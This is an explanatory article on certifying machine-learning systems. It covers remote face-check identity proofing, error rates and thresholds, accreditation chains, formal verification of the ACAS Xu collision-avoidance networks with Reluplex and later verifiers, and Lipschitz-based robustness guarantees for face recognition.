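# Certifying machine learning systems against formal specifications, with AI-based identity checks as the main case

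## What certification, accreditation and formal specification mean for a face check

Certification is a statement by an assessor that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Assessors have certified lifts, seat belts and electrical plugs for decades, and they now also certify systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One such system is the remote face check. A bank, employer or government office asks a person to photograph an identity document and then their own face, and software decides whether the two faces belong to the same person.

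How much a certificate shows depends on the requirement behind it. Engineers can state some requirements mathematically and prove that a program meets them in every case. Other requirements limit how often a system may make errors, and a laboratory checks them by testing the system on a sample of people. Face checks are mostly held to these error limits because of how the software gets from a photograph to a decision.

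### One check from start to finish

Suppose a woman opens a bank account from home. The bank, or a contractor, must carry out identity proofing, which means establishing that she is the person named in the identity evidence she presents. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this work into three steps. The bank or contractor works out which single person the applicant claims to be (resolution), checks that her document and details are genuine (validation), and then checks that she is the document's rightful owner (verification). The face check is part of verification.

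She begins by photographing her passport. Software compares the machine-readable lines at the foot of the page with the printed details and looks for signs of tampering. It also takes the portrait, either from her photograph of the page or from the passport's chip, which her phone can read by radio. The software will later compare this portrait, called the reference, with her face. No later step can correct a bad reference. If a fraudster puts his own picture into a forged passport, the face comparison won't reveal the forgery, because his face will match the picture.

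Then she takes a selfie. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies such products, calls the selfie the sample in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Before anyone can rely on it, the system has to establish that the camera saw a living person who was there. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds recorded or generated video straight into the system. Face comparison stops neither attack, because the attacker supplies the victim's own face or a good copy of it. Providers therefore add separate attack detection, which has its own standards and tests, and look for technical traces such as a virtual camera or a phone with its protections removed. Temoshok and colleagues concede that live capture and presentation attack detection make injection harder but do not stop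 every case.

The learned component is a neural network that turns each of the two images into an embedding, a list of numbers, commonly several hundred of them. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Developers train the network on photographs of a great many people, without anyone writing down what makes two faces the same. They adjust it until pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

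The software then compares the two lists and produces a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The program treats the two lists as geometric arrows. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when the arrows point the same way. With toy embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

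To turn a score into a decision, the operator needs a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025), which uses a well-known face network called ArcFace, sets the threshold at 0.5. This is a point on ArcFace's own scale, not a 50% chance that the faces belong to one person, and a different network may well need a different threshold.

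If the woman's score clears the threshold and the attack checks detect no attack, the bank can open her account. If her score falls short, she can usually try again. NIST recommends that providers offer trained staff who can take over when the automatic comparison fails.

### False accepts, false rejects and the threshold

A face check can make two kinds of error. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor transactions it wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine transactions it wrongly refuses. The false match rate and the false non-match rate measure the same errors for single comparisons between two images.

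A vendor's error rates for single comparisons are not enough to predict how its product will perform per transaction, because a transaction can contain several attempts. If a system has a false match rate of 0.01% and allows three tries, an impostor would have about a 0.03% chance of getting through, assuming the tries are independent. Retries also help genuine users, but less than multiplying the single-attempt rejection rates would suggest, because someone with a nine-year-old passport portrait is compared against the same portrait each time.

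Raising the threshold lowers false accepts and raises false rejects. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, notes that a system can reach an arbitrarily low false match rate by rejecting nearly everyone, including genuine users, and can avoid all false non-matches by accepting everyone. The useful settings lie in between. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) moves the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and computes both error rates at each of the 201 settings. An operator has to pick one point on the resulting curve, called the operating point.

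In a hypothetical year, 1,000,000 genuine users and 10,000 impostors go through a face check, and the operator is considering two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| FRR | 1% | 3% |
| Impostors who pass | 10 | 1 |
| Genuine users refused | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The higher threshold stops nine more impostors but turns away 20,000 more genuine users, or about 2,200 for each extra impostor stopped. That may be justified for a service that pays out large sums, but not for a library card, because an impostor can do much less harm with one. At the lower threshold, the system refuses 10,000 genuine users and 9,990 impostors, so about half of the refusals that staff review involve genuine users. At the higher threshold, that share rises to three quarters.

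The answer also depends on how many impostors try to get through. With 100 of them instead of 10,000, the same change of threshold would stop, on average, less than a tenth of one impostor, and it would still refuse 20,000 more genuine users. No laboratory can measure the number of future fraudsters or the harm that each would do. A tester can establish the two error rates at a given threshold, but somebody has to take responsibility for choosing the threshold, which means judging how much harm each kind of error would do. Because the error rates change with the threshold, a test result obtained at one threshold does not apply to a product running at another.

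The figure of ten impostors is probably optimistic. In accuracy tests, testers usually simulate an impostor by comparing one person's image with another's. The FIDO Alliance's rules repeat a warning from the international biometrics vocabulary that such comparisons are a poor model of how a system behaves with real impostors. For example, a fraudster with several stolen passports can choose the one whose owner looks most like him.

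The trade-off between security and convenience holds for one network and one kind of picture. A better network, or better pictures, can lower both error rates together. NIST runs a continuing evaluation of face-matching algorithms, and *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology, reports the results as of October 2026. When algorithms compared visa photographs with pictures taken by border officers, with the false match rate held at one in a million, the best one missed 0.14% of genuine pairs and the median one 0.78%. When they compared border pictures with pictures from unattended kiosks, where people look down at the camera and the frame sometimes cuts off part of the face, the best missed 3.34% and the median 13.17%, even though NIST allowed ten times the false match rate. A selfie taken at home is more like a kiosk picture than a visa photograph, so accuracy on good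 photographs is weak evidence of how well remote checks work.

### From accreditation body to certificate

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that what a supplier delivers meets the requirements specified or claimed, according to the British Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023). It includes testing and certification, which people often confuse. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not certify anyone, distinguishes the two in its guide *Conformity assessment*. Testing determines a product's characteristics, usually in a laboratory, while certification is written assurance from an independent body that the product meets specific requirements. A laboratory might measure a face check's false reject rate at 2.4%, and somebody else may then decide whether that is good enough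 and sign the certificate.

Certification differs from a vendor's own declaration because it is independent. An organisation that tests, audits or certifies against a standard is a conformity assessment body. It works within a scheme, which ISO defines in a draft standard as a set of rules and procedures that describes the objects of assessment, identifies the requirements and provides the method. Certificates for the same kind of product can therefore mean quite different things if they come from different schemes.

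Accreditation is the usual reason to trust an assessor. It is a formal finding that an assessor or laboratory is competent to do a particular kind of assessment. The Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* guidance calls this "checking the checkers". Britain has a single national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and its counterparts in other countries evaluate it.

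In Britain, the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA), part of the government, writes the rules for digital identity services. OfDIA's *Certification* (2025) explains that UKAS accredits conformity assessment bodies, which evaluate each provider's service at least once a year and certify it if it meets the rules. UKAS assesses the competence of these bodies but does not certify the face check itself, so all the direct evidence about the service comes from the bodies' evaluations. Even rigorous accreditation cannot make up for a vague requirement or a test that is too easy.

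Not every certificate has this chain behind it. The Department for Business and Trade reports concern among British certification bodies about the growing number of organisations that offer certification without UKAS accreditation. The word "accreditation" is also used more loosely. The FIDO Alliance accredits the laboratories that test for its own certificates, which may be a good arrangement but is not accreditation by a national body. Even an accredited certificate has limited legal standing. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry taken from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, includes a note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

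The meaning of a certificate also depends on what the assessor examined. A product certificate might cover one version of a face-matching program at a stated threshold. A service certificate covers a continuing operation, which can include how the provider inspects documents, trains staff and handles fraud, as well as the software. British policy documents blur this distinction by counting services as products. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself. The most familiar management-system standard is ISO 9001, for quality management, which UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* (2020) describes as applicable to any organisation, whatever its product or service.

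Organisations can now also have their management systems for artificial intelligence certified, under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* presents BSI, a British standards and certification company, as the first body that UKAS accredited to certify organisations against the standard. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard focuses on organisational practices and processes, whereas a law such as the European Union's AI Act targets individual AI systems. A vendor could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its matcher refused one genuine user in ten. The auditor would have examined how the company sets targets and reviews its systems, so a customer who wants to know whether the face check works needs a different certificate.

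### A property to prove or a limit to test

The word "specification" also has two meanings, and much of the confusion about certifying learned components comes from sliding between them.

A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematics or logic, so a system either meets it or doesn't. For a network f, it often takes this form: for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has the property Q. In aviation, for example, a collision-avoidance network may be required to keep its score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed number whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Formal verification is a proof that the system meets such a requirement for every input the specification covers, so a single counterexample disproves the claim. Images have too many possible inputs to check one by one. A small colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours,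 can take 256 to the power of 37,632 different forms, so a proof has to cover the whole set at once.

A written standard is a requirement in ordinary language, often with numerical limits, which an assessor must interpret. For example, NIST's guidelines, by Temoshok and colleagues, require a face comparison to have a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. Both rates depend on the people, cameras and lighting involved. The guidelines also require providers to assess performance in conditions "substantially similar" to those of real use, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. A system could also be well within the limits while failing on particular people, for example by confusing one pair of twins every time.

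Testing against such a limit involves sampling uncertainty. Marshalkin used a public collection of face photographs with 3,000 impostor pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of false matches among them is 0.3, so finding none would be very weak evidence that the rate was that low. He reported his main results at a rate of 1 in 100 instead.

A face check should accept two pictures if and only if they show the same person. This requirement is clear in English, but nobody knows how to state it mathematically, because no formula picks out, from all possible arrangements of pixels, the ones that show a particular person. If somebody had such a formula, there would be no need to train a network. Other parts of the system are easy to specify formally. For example, an engineer could prove that a program follows the rule "declare a match whenever the score exceeds 0.5",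 but the proof would not establish whether the right people score above 0.5.

Some results fall between proof and plain measurement. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) proves a limit on the false accept rate under stated assumptions. Its title refers to a weakness in setting thresholds on sample pairs of images. A thousand people yield 499,500 pairs, but each person appears in 999 of them, so one unusual face can distort many results together. The proved limit still applies only to a rate, and it protects a live service only as far as the assumptions hold for the people who use it.

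### Trust and trustworthiness

People often justify certificates by saying that they create trust. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made this distinction in a briefing on digital identity. According to Biometric Update's *Trustworthiness vs. Trust*, the briefing deals with how to build systems that are "deserving of trust", rather than whether people believe in them. It lists security, privacy, ethics, robustness, reliability and resiliency as the qualities to examine. Matching accuracy, which face tests measure best, bears on only some of these qualities.

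People's trust in a face check may not match its trustworthiness. Customers may use one that a printed photograph can fool, because it is quick and has never failed them personally. They may also avoid a very good one after reading about somebody else's data breach. Surveys and usage figures measure trust, but assessing trustworthiness requires tests, proofs and the record of what went wrong in use.

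A certificate can affect both how trustworthy a system is and how much customers trust it. If an assessor finds that a system accepts masks and the vendor repairs it to pass, the system has become more trustworthy, whether or not customers hear of the repair. Customers may also trust a system more because the vendor's website carries a certification mark, even if the assessment changed nothing. Official accounts tend to stress the effect on customers. The first benefit of conformity assessment on the Department for Business and Trade's list is that it can give purchasers confidence in what they use. Whether that confidence is warranted depends on the requirement, the test and the threshold.

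## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The clearest example of a learned component meeting a formal specification is a set of small neural networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. The networks belong to ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new family of collision-avoidance systems. Researchers proved properties of the networks mathematically but did not certify them for flight, because they were an early prototype.

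### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a table that maps sensor measurements to manoeuvres. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware could hold it. The designers then trained networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

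The networks are smaller than the table but harder to certify. An engineer can in principle inspect every entry in a finite table, but a network also produces outputs for all the inputs between those entries. Testers ran earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the tested points.

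Each network takes five numbers as input:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's own heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the drone's heading |
| v_own | speed of the drone |
| v_int | speed of the intruder |

The advisory also depends on the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation and on the previous advisory. The designers picked a fixed set of values for each and trained one network for every combination, for a total of 45. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers.

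The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

### One property as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. One of them covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone, and it limits the score for "clear of conflict". With distance in feet and speed in feet per second, it reads:

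if ρ ≥ 55,947.691 and v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500

The intruder is therefore at least 17 kilometres away and moving at no more than 18 metres per second, while the drone flies at about 350. The conditions do not restrict the two angles, so the property covers an intruder in any direction and on any heading. The requirement is modest because it only keeps the score for "clear of conflict" from getting very high, and another advisory could still score lower and be chosen.

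To prove the property, a solver keeps the three conditions, replaces the conclusion with its opposite (a score above 1,500), and searches for an input that satisfies all four inequalities. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive and outputs z, and it is "off" when z is negative and outputs 0. For any fixed choice of which units are on and off, the network becomes a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then decide whether those equations and the inequalities of the property have a common solution. But 300 units allow 2 to the power of 300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

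A network with two hidden units, adapted from the example in the paper, is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input, x. One hidden unit outputs max(0, x), the other outputs max(0, −x), and the network's output y is their sum. Suppose y must stay below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. A violation would be an x in that range with y ≥ 1.5.

| max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Possible x | Output y | Largest y |
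|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the property holds. A third unit would double the table to eight cases.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids listing the cases where it can. It treats the sum going into a unit and the value coming out as separate variables, and it lets them disagree for a while. Take the question of whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at 0 and repairs one problem at a time:

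1. The output y is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two units, it raises the value coming out of max(0, x) to 0.5.
3. The sum going into that unit is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises this too. That means raising x to 0.5.
4. The sum going into the other unit becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, which is correct.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 answers the question without any splitting into cases.

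Repairs can also repeat without making progress. Katz and colleagues therefore had the solver split a unit into its on and off cases after five attempts to repair it. The solver also tracks the range of values each variable can take. If the sum going into a unit can no longer be negative, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split about a tenth of the units, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

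Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions about two of the networks, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The other solvers had the same limit of four hours per question. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three. Two general-purpose logic solvers answered two each, and two others answered none. All eight questions had a solution, so the comparison shows how fast the solvers find examples more than how fast they prove that none exist.

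No such solver can be fast on every network, unless a great many other hard problems turn out to be easy. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a claimed violation quickly by running the network on it, which puts the problem in the class NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in that class, they translated a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes "not c" as 1 − c, and it computes a clause with the formula

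1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

where p, q and r are the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the clauses, and its output can equal the number of clauses only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody has such a method. This is a statement about the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier than that.

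### What the solver proved

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" score below the limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
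| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | proved | 83 hours |

In all, the solver produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and timed out on five others. For the most demanding property, it made 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

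People still had to interpret the counterexamples. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations in the second row were later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That may well be right, but it means the written property was not quite what the designers wanted. In the other violation, a network's output differed from the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. The plan was to retrain the network, which would change its weights, so every proof about the old network would have to be run again.

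The proofs also cover only single advisories. Whether a drone avoids a collision while following a series of them depends on how both aircraft move between advisories, a question Katz and colleagues left for later work. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, points out that methods for checking one step generally do not work for such feedback loops without further abstraction.

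### Why the requirement could be written down

ACAS Xu was a favourable case, mostly because it has only five inputs, each a physical quantity with a known range. "Far away and much slower" can be written as three inequalities, and a pilot could judge whether the numbers are sensible. The designers also had the table, which gave them an independent answer to compare with the network's.

Having few inputs also helps the solver, which can split the input space into boxes and check each one separately. Halving the range of each of the five inputs gives 32 boxes, whereas doing the same for the 37,632 values in a small colour picture would give 2^37,632 boxes.

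Writing a formal specification takes work even when it concerns physical quantities. Fink and colleagues, who work on control systems at the particle physics laboratory CERN, describe a process in which a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, and a formal methods specialist encodes it for a tool. They report that the process usually takes several rounds because these people use different vocabularies and often misunderstand one another. A rule that a temperature must never exceed 60°C can at least be encoded, but a face check has no comparable rule, so researchers instead prove that small changes to a picture do not alter the result.

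### Faster methods and larger networks

Most leading verifiers now combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation computes bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. In the two-unit network, x lies between −1 and 1, so each unit lies between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to rule out y = 1.5, because they allow both units to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

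Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem and computing the ranges again for each branch. The second unit is 0 when x ≥ 0, and the first is 0 when x ≤ 0. In both branches y lies between 0 and 1, which completes the proof. Modern tools get tighter bounds by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, and they process many branches at once on graphics processors.

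Results from an annual competition show that verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools, up from the eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The ACAS Xu properties, now expanded to 186 instances (pairs of a network and a property), have become one of the easier tests. Three tools settled every instance within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Reluplex had taken almost three hours per network on average for the property about a distant, slow intruder, though some of the speedup comes from better hardware. The number of violations is not directly comparable with 2017 because the competition applies four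 of the properties to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had left out.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. Results for α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks vary a good deal:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Settled |
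|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some VGGNet-16 instances leave little to check, despite the network's 138 million parameters, because only one pixel can vary. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their operations are harder to bound. Organisers of such benchmarks also remove instances that are too easy, so the percentages do not estimate how often verification works in general.

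A better estimate, at least for favourable networks, comes from six image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs possible. α,β-CROWN failed to answer 5% of 60,000 robustness questions about them within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for the worst network. This training reduces accuracy. Two of the networks, designed to withstand very small changes to a picture, classified 84% and 85% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When the designers required resistance to changes four times as large, accuracy on the same kind of pictures fell to about 58%.

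### When the verifier is wrong

A computer proof can be wrong if the program that produced it makes errors, and one source of error is rounding. Computers usually store numbers to a limited precision, and Reluplex may perform millions of operations in which small errors add up. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer.

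The network itself also rounds when it runs, and different software can round differently. Before 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the required limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. The new rules require a counterexample to meet the input limits exactly, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. An engineer can partly guard against this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one that matters, such as 1,490 instead of 1,500.

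Ordinary bugs are the other source of error. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Even on the familiar ACAS Xu networks, ACT received three penalties.

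Some errors probably go unnoticed. ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer instances, while no other tool settled more than 123, so up to 77 of ACT's proofs may have no support from any other tool. ACT may have a better method, but it ranked only tenth overall. The benchmark's makers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers.

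A more reliable approach is to have the verifier produce evidence that others can check. If it reports a violation, anyone can run the network on the counterexample. To show that no violation exists, it needs to supply a proof certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. This certificate is a mathematical object, unrelated to the certificates that assessors issue. Marabou, a verifier that uses the same general approach as Reluplex, can produce such records.

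In the branch where x ≥ 0, the two-unit network reduces to the equation y − x = 0, with x at most 1, and a violation needs y to be at least 1.5. Multiplying the equation by −1 gives x − y = 0. But x − y is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it can never be 0. The multiplier −1 therefore certifies that this branch contains no violation. For a full-size network, the certificate is a tree of all the splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints of a branch have no solution. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them took a long search.

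The checking program could have bugs too, and Marabou's original checker, written in C++, had not been proved correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. On average, the process took more than four and a half times as long as the original verification and checking. The guarantee covers only the constraints that the checker receives. If somebody mistranslated the network or typed 15,000 instead of 1,500, the certificate would be valid, but for the wrong constraints.

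The competition does not yet require certificates when a tool reports that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation rules for machine learning are still being written, and they rely far more on documented process than on proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to cover the aviation uses named in the EU's AI Act first and others later.

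EASA's proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A drone that turned by itself on a network's advice would therefore probably fall outside it. The proposal deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

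Manufacturers also need an industry standard that sets out how to comply. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on one together since 2019, numbered ARP6983/ED-324. Their presentation to American regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in November 2026 *GURU*, by Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, still described the standard as in development. The draft that EUROCAE opened for comment in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) has the words "Process Standard" in its title. Under such a standard, a developer shows that it defined the operating conditions, managed the training data, tested the network and kept records of each step.

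A proof like the ones for ACAS Xu could serve as evidence within that process, and the industry is exploring the idea. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for learned components in 2023. Collins also supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft part has left. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. But proving ten properties would not replace the rest of the evidence, because a network can satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in situations they don't cover.

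Engineers can also limit what the network can do. Grosvenor and colleagues find that guidance in aviation and other fields converges on placing a learned component behind an independent monitor, with hard limits on its actions and a person supervising. Their company builds systems this way, so they have an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. For ACAS Xu, a monitor could block "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is close and directly ahead. Engineers could verify that rule by conventional means, regardless of what has been proved about the 45 networks.

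## A robustness proof for face recognition, and what it leaves unspecified

Nobody can write rules for faces like the ones for ACAS Xu, so researchers have proved the more modest property that a small enough change to a picture cannot alter a face network's decision. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) present their theorem in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* as the first of its kind for open-set face recognition, where a system has to compare people who were not in its training data.

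The theorem addresses a known weakness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the underlying method, explains that in many trained networks, a change too slight for people to notice can still alter the output. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. They rarely occur by chance, so a laboratory that photographs a few hundred volunteers is unlikely to come across one, but an attacker can search for them with relatively little computation.

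Researchers in this field use "certificate" to mean the size of change below which the decision is guaranteed to stay the same. "Guaranteed radius" is a clearer name.

### Why methods for classifiers did not carry over

Most earlier work dealt with classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as cat, dog and lorry. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. To limit how far the scores can move, researchers use a Lipschitz constant L, which caps the factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs:

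|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. If the top score leads by 1.2 and L is 1, no change smaller than 1.2/√2, or about 0.85, can change which score is highest. We divide by √2 because one change can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time.

A face check has no such list. A woman opening a bank account from home was almost certainly not in the training data, so the network has no class for her and no leading score to protect. The software instead compares the directions of two embeddings using cosine similarity. This measure ignores the embeddings' lengths, but length affects robustness. Moving the tip of a vector by 0.5 can turn it by as much as 30 degrees if its length is 1, but by less than 3 degrees if its length is 10. Paik and colleagues therefore needed a proof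 about angles.

Their claim to be first is narrow. *LipSim* (2023) had already combined a Lipschitz-limited network with cosine similarity to get a provably robust measure of how alike two pictures look. But visual similarity doesn't settle identity, because two photographs of one person can look quite different and photographs of two brothers can look much the same.

### From a pixel change to an angle

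Suppose the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that L is 1, and an attacker alters the selfie x by an amount e. The reference portrait stays as it was. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. The embedding f(x) moves by at most e, because the network cannot stretch distances.
2. Imagine f(x) as an arrow of length |f(x)|, with a ball of radius e around its tip. The new tip lies somewhere in that ball. The arrow turns furthest when it just grazes the ball, and there it forms a right angle with the ball's radius. The sine of the turn is then e/|f(x)|, so the embedding turns by at most arcsin(e/|f(x)|).
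3. The angle between the selfie's embedding and the portrait's embedding changes by no more than this turn.
4. The decision changes only if that angle crosses the threshold. If the gap between the angle and the threshold is m degrees, a turn of less than m leaves the decision alone.

The decision therefore holds as long as

e < |f(x)| · sin(m)

for any margin m up to 90 degrees.

This agrees with Paik and colleagues, who prove that the 1-Lipschitz condition is sufficient, find that the guaranteed radius is proportional to the length of the embedding, and derive an upper bound on the radius that a system can achieve. Since a sine is never more than 1, the formula also implies that the radius can't exceed the length of the embedding. If e were larger than that length, the ball would contain the arrow's starting point and the new arrow could point anywhere.

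For example, the threshold might be 60 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.5. The woman's selfie lies 45 degrees from her passport portrait, a similarity of 0.71, so the margin is 15 degrees. If its embedding has length 2, the guaranteed radius is 2 × sin(15°), or about 0.52. An impostor at 75 degrees, with an embedding of the same length, is also 15 degrees from the threshold, so no change smaller than that radius can get him accepted.

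In a remote check, the attacker may control both pictures. The angles by which the two embeddings turn then add up, and if both embeddings have length 2, the guarantee covers changes of only up to 0.26 in each.

### How much change the guarantee covers

Each value in the picture runs from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. A change of 0.52 spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a 112-by-112 colour picture alters each value by 0.0027, about two thirds of one of the 256 levels. An ordinary file stores only whole levels, but an attacker who submits one could change a little under half of the values by one level each and stay within the radius.

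| Change to the picture | Size | Within 0.52? |
|---|---|---|
| One value changed by 100 levels | 0.39 | yes |
| Every value raised by 1 level | 0.76 | no |
| Every value raised by 10 levels | 7.6 | no |
| 5% of the pixels changed by 100 levels, as with a pair of glasses | 17 | no |

The theorem does not guarantee that the decision will stay the same after a change outside the radius, such as a slight brightening, although a good network will probably ignore a change that small. The changes that matter most in a face check, such as new glasses, a beard or nine years of aging, are all far outside the radius.

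The guarantee is therefore mainly useful against an attacker who alters the digital image, since holding a mask up to the camera changes the image far more than the guarantee allows. But an attacker who can inject a picture could more easily submit a photograph of the victim. The theorem would matter most where another safeguard, such as a staff member who looks at the selfie, forces the impostor to submit a picture that still looks like himself.

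### Building the network and paying for the limit

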